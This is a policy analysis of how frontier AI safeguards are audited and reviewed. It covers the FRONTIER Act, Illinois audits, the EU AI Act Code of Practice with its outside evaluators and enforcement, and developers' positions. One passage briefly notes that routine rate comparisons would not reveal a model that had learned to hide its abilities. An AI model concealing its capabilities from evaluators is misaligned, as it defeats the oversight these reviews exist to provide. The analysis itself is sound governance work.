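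The reversal makes sense because the adequacy of an AI developer's safeguards can change faster than anything else under review, so the frequent check has to address it. Safeguards may be good enough in March and useless against a more capable model in June, even though nobody has broken a rule. Accounting rules, by contrast, rarely change between March and June, so a company that recorded its sales properly in one quarter can usually do the same in the next.

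But this repeats the most labor-intensive work most often. One compromise would be a deep adequacy review every year and a light one six months later. If the deep review took 30 person-months and the light one took 8, reviewing five developers would take 190 person-months a year, or about 21 assessors instead of 33.

A light review could still find some serious problems. Suppose a developer's filter blocks 20 of every million requests as dangerous in one quarter, and five of every million in the next. An IVO that asked about the drop might learn that engineers had turned the filter off for large business customers. Comparing these rates would not reveal a model that had learned to hide its abilities, so a major release should still trigger a deep review.

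The Under Secretary would have to allow this compromise. Each regular report needs a "detailed assessment", so the light report would have to rely on earlier tests wherever nothing relevant had changed.

Readers would also need to know which kind of report they had, because "We found no sign that our last conclusions are wrong" is a much weaker statement than "the safeguards are adequate". The annual audits have a similar problem, since neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act specifies a level of assurance, and ISAE 3000 allows either limited or reasonable assurance. Developers and auditors should name the level in their contract, and the auditor should repeat it next to the signature.

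### The EU's model reports and outside evaluators

The European Union instead has developers assess themselves and outsiders test the models. Its AI Act sets special duties for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws.

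Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code contains these measures:

| Measure | What the developer does | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Assesses whether its framework is adequate and whether it followed it | Every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if there is reason to doubt either |
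| 3.5 | Gives outside evaluators free access to its models | After release |
| 7.6 | Updates its report on a model's risks | When its case for accepting the risk is materially weaker; at least every six months for its most capable models |
| 7.7 | Gives the EU's AI Office the report, with redactions only where national security law requires them | By the time of release, and within five business days of an update |
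| Appendix 3.5 | Has independent external evaluators test the model | During each full risk assessment |

Measure 1.3 covers both compliance and adequacy, but the developer assesses itself on both. The Code does not require an outsider to check whether the developer followed its framework. Outside evaluators would test the model, but they would not have to judge the nine-in-ten biological threshold. The AI Office would have to decide whether to challenge that threshold. It would at least have the developer's reasons, because Measure 4.1 requires developers to justify their thresholds and include a safety margin.

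The Code's triggers are better than the FRONTIER Act's in one respect, because a developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before offering the changed model to customers. In the earlier example of a major release on 15 June, the IVO's report would have arrived on 6 July, whereas the Code would have required the developer to finish its assessment by 15 June. The developer could send the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considered it to be acting in good faith and had received an interim report explaining why the risk was acceptable.

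The developer must also list the conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting the risk, and must update the report if any of them occurs. This is close to giving each finding an expiry date, though the developer chooses the conditions.

A developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed in relevant ways since the last report, if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify as similarly safe or safer, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must pose no materially different danger.

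The same comparison lets a developer release a model without independent external evaluators. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code appeared, even if it never went through the Code's full assessment. This matters less than it might because few leading models released in late 2026 are likely to be as weak as those from early 2025.

The other exception applies when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer has to search early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer that wanted to avoid outside testing could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept, so the AI Office should ask to see the terms as well as the result of the search.

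interface's *Position Statement* recommended third-party assessment by default, with an exemption only when a four-week search failed. The European think tank also wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors. The Code comes close to the first recommendation but adds the exemption for similar models. It has no accreditation scheme, so the developer decides who is qualified, though it must explain its choice.

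The Code protects evaluators' time and ability to publish better than the American texts do. Under the Code, 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations, while the American texts set no minimum. When evaluators test a model after release, the developer can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days, and it can't retaliate against them for what they publish if they follow the agreed rules. Some of Anthropic's evaluators need the company's approval to publish.

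### Enforcement in Europe

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are mandatory. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, 3% is $300 million, which is also the FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty for one violation lasting 300 days.

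The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission has not named the recipients. If a developer's answers are insufficient, the Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92.

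Developers have more time to bring older models into line with the AI Act. The deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 is 2 August 2027, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*.

This design depends heavily on the regulator, because no outside firm has to check the developer's account of its compliance. When the Code appeared, the experts who led drafting of its safety chapter called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. They expected the rules to cover only about five to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

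### Who supports which design

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, and on 15 September it also backed a federal mandate. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, supported the FRONTIER Act's proposal for third-party assessment. OpenAI supports parts of the bill but not necessarily all of it. It has a practical reason to accept a federal audit, because Illinois will require one anyway and a single national audit would be easier than several state versions.

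Anthropic's position has been less steady. In June it proposed that developers publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. This was close to a recurring review, and it guarded against developers picking lenient evaluators better than the FRONTIER Act does.

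The draft bill that Anthropic later showed to some congressional offices was weaker. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes periodic evaluations by evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects auditors under such a law to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". Bullock still called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

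In a reply quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, and that Anthropic was still considering how to prevent evaluator shopping and would propose requirements for evaluators. That is a reasonable explanation for an early draft, but a law that required evaluations before solving this problem could fill the market with lenient evaluators. thezvi adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only way to see inside the company.

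The draft would also override the Illinois audit law. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so its position is consistent only if the draft counts as a strong law. Cimino said the company would revise the language to clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

The Foundation for American Innovation and Fathom both support the FRONTIER Act's combination of audits and reviews. King, of the foundation, likes that it matches effort to risk. King would also let models qualify as frontier models through their scores on government-chosen benchmarks, which would bring in capable models that took less computing to train. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants competing verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes. Those outcomes are a good measure of whether a filter works, but they don't work well for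 rare catastrophes.

AVERI, the nonprofit behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, wants the depth and timing of audits to depend on what they examine. Nat Purser of AVERI told Hashim that a federal law overriding state safety laws should at least be able to "evolve in time". A law that required a fixed yearly audit, with no agency to update the requirement, would not meet that standard.

The trade group CCIA objects that lawmakers should define what an audit measures before they require one. This objection is much stronger against adequacy reviews than against compliance audits, because compliance auditors can already measure a developer against its own framework. It is also a good reason to write standards soon, since assessors learn a lot about what they can measure by doing assessments.

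Opponents of federal preemption want stronger state laws to survive. If those laws survive, a developer could face an Illinois audit, a federal audit and review by an IVO. One auditor could avoid duplicating work across the two audits by testing against the longer Illinois list and writing a single report that met both laws.

### Choosing a design

A lawmaker could start from the aim or constraint that matters most:

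| Aim or constraint | Design that fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers keep their published promises | Annual compliance audit against the whole law, as in Illinois | Developers may promise less |
| Find thresholds and safeguards that are too weak | Recurring adequacy review | Honest assessors may disagree about acceptable risk |
| Catch problems before a risky release | Review triggered by the first wide internal use and finished before release | A slow review delays the product |
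| Too few specialists for two deep reviews a year | One deep adequacy review, a light one six months later, and triggered reviews after major changes | The light review gives only limited assurance |
| Several mid-sized developers and few IVOs | Annual audit of a framework that promises regular outside tests | The auditor does not judge the tests |
| A regulator with strong technical staff | Developers' own reports before release, outside evaluators and the regulator's own tests, as in the EU | Nobody outside the company has to check compliance |
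| A state with no technical agency | Annual compliance audit, with the full report going to the attorney general | Weak thresholds can pass |
| Assessors who depend on developers for income | Either design, with random assignment and payment from a common pool | Needs an official body to run it |

Several of these circumstances will often apply at once. For example, a lawmaker may want to find weak safeguards when there is no agreement on how much risk is acceptable. The lawmaker could then have assessors report only what they can measure and leave the verdict to an official. If specialists are also scarce, the first reviews could cover only the most urgent risks, with a compliance audit for everything else.
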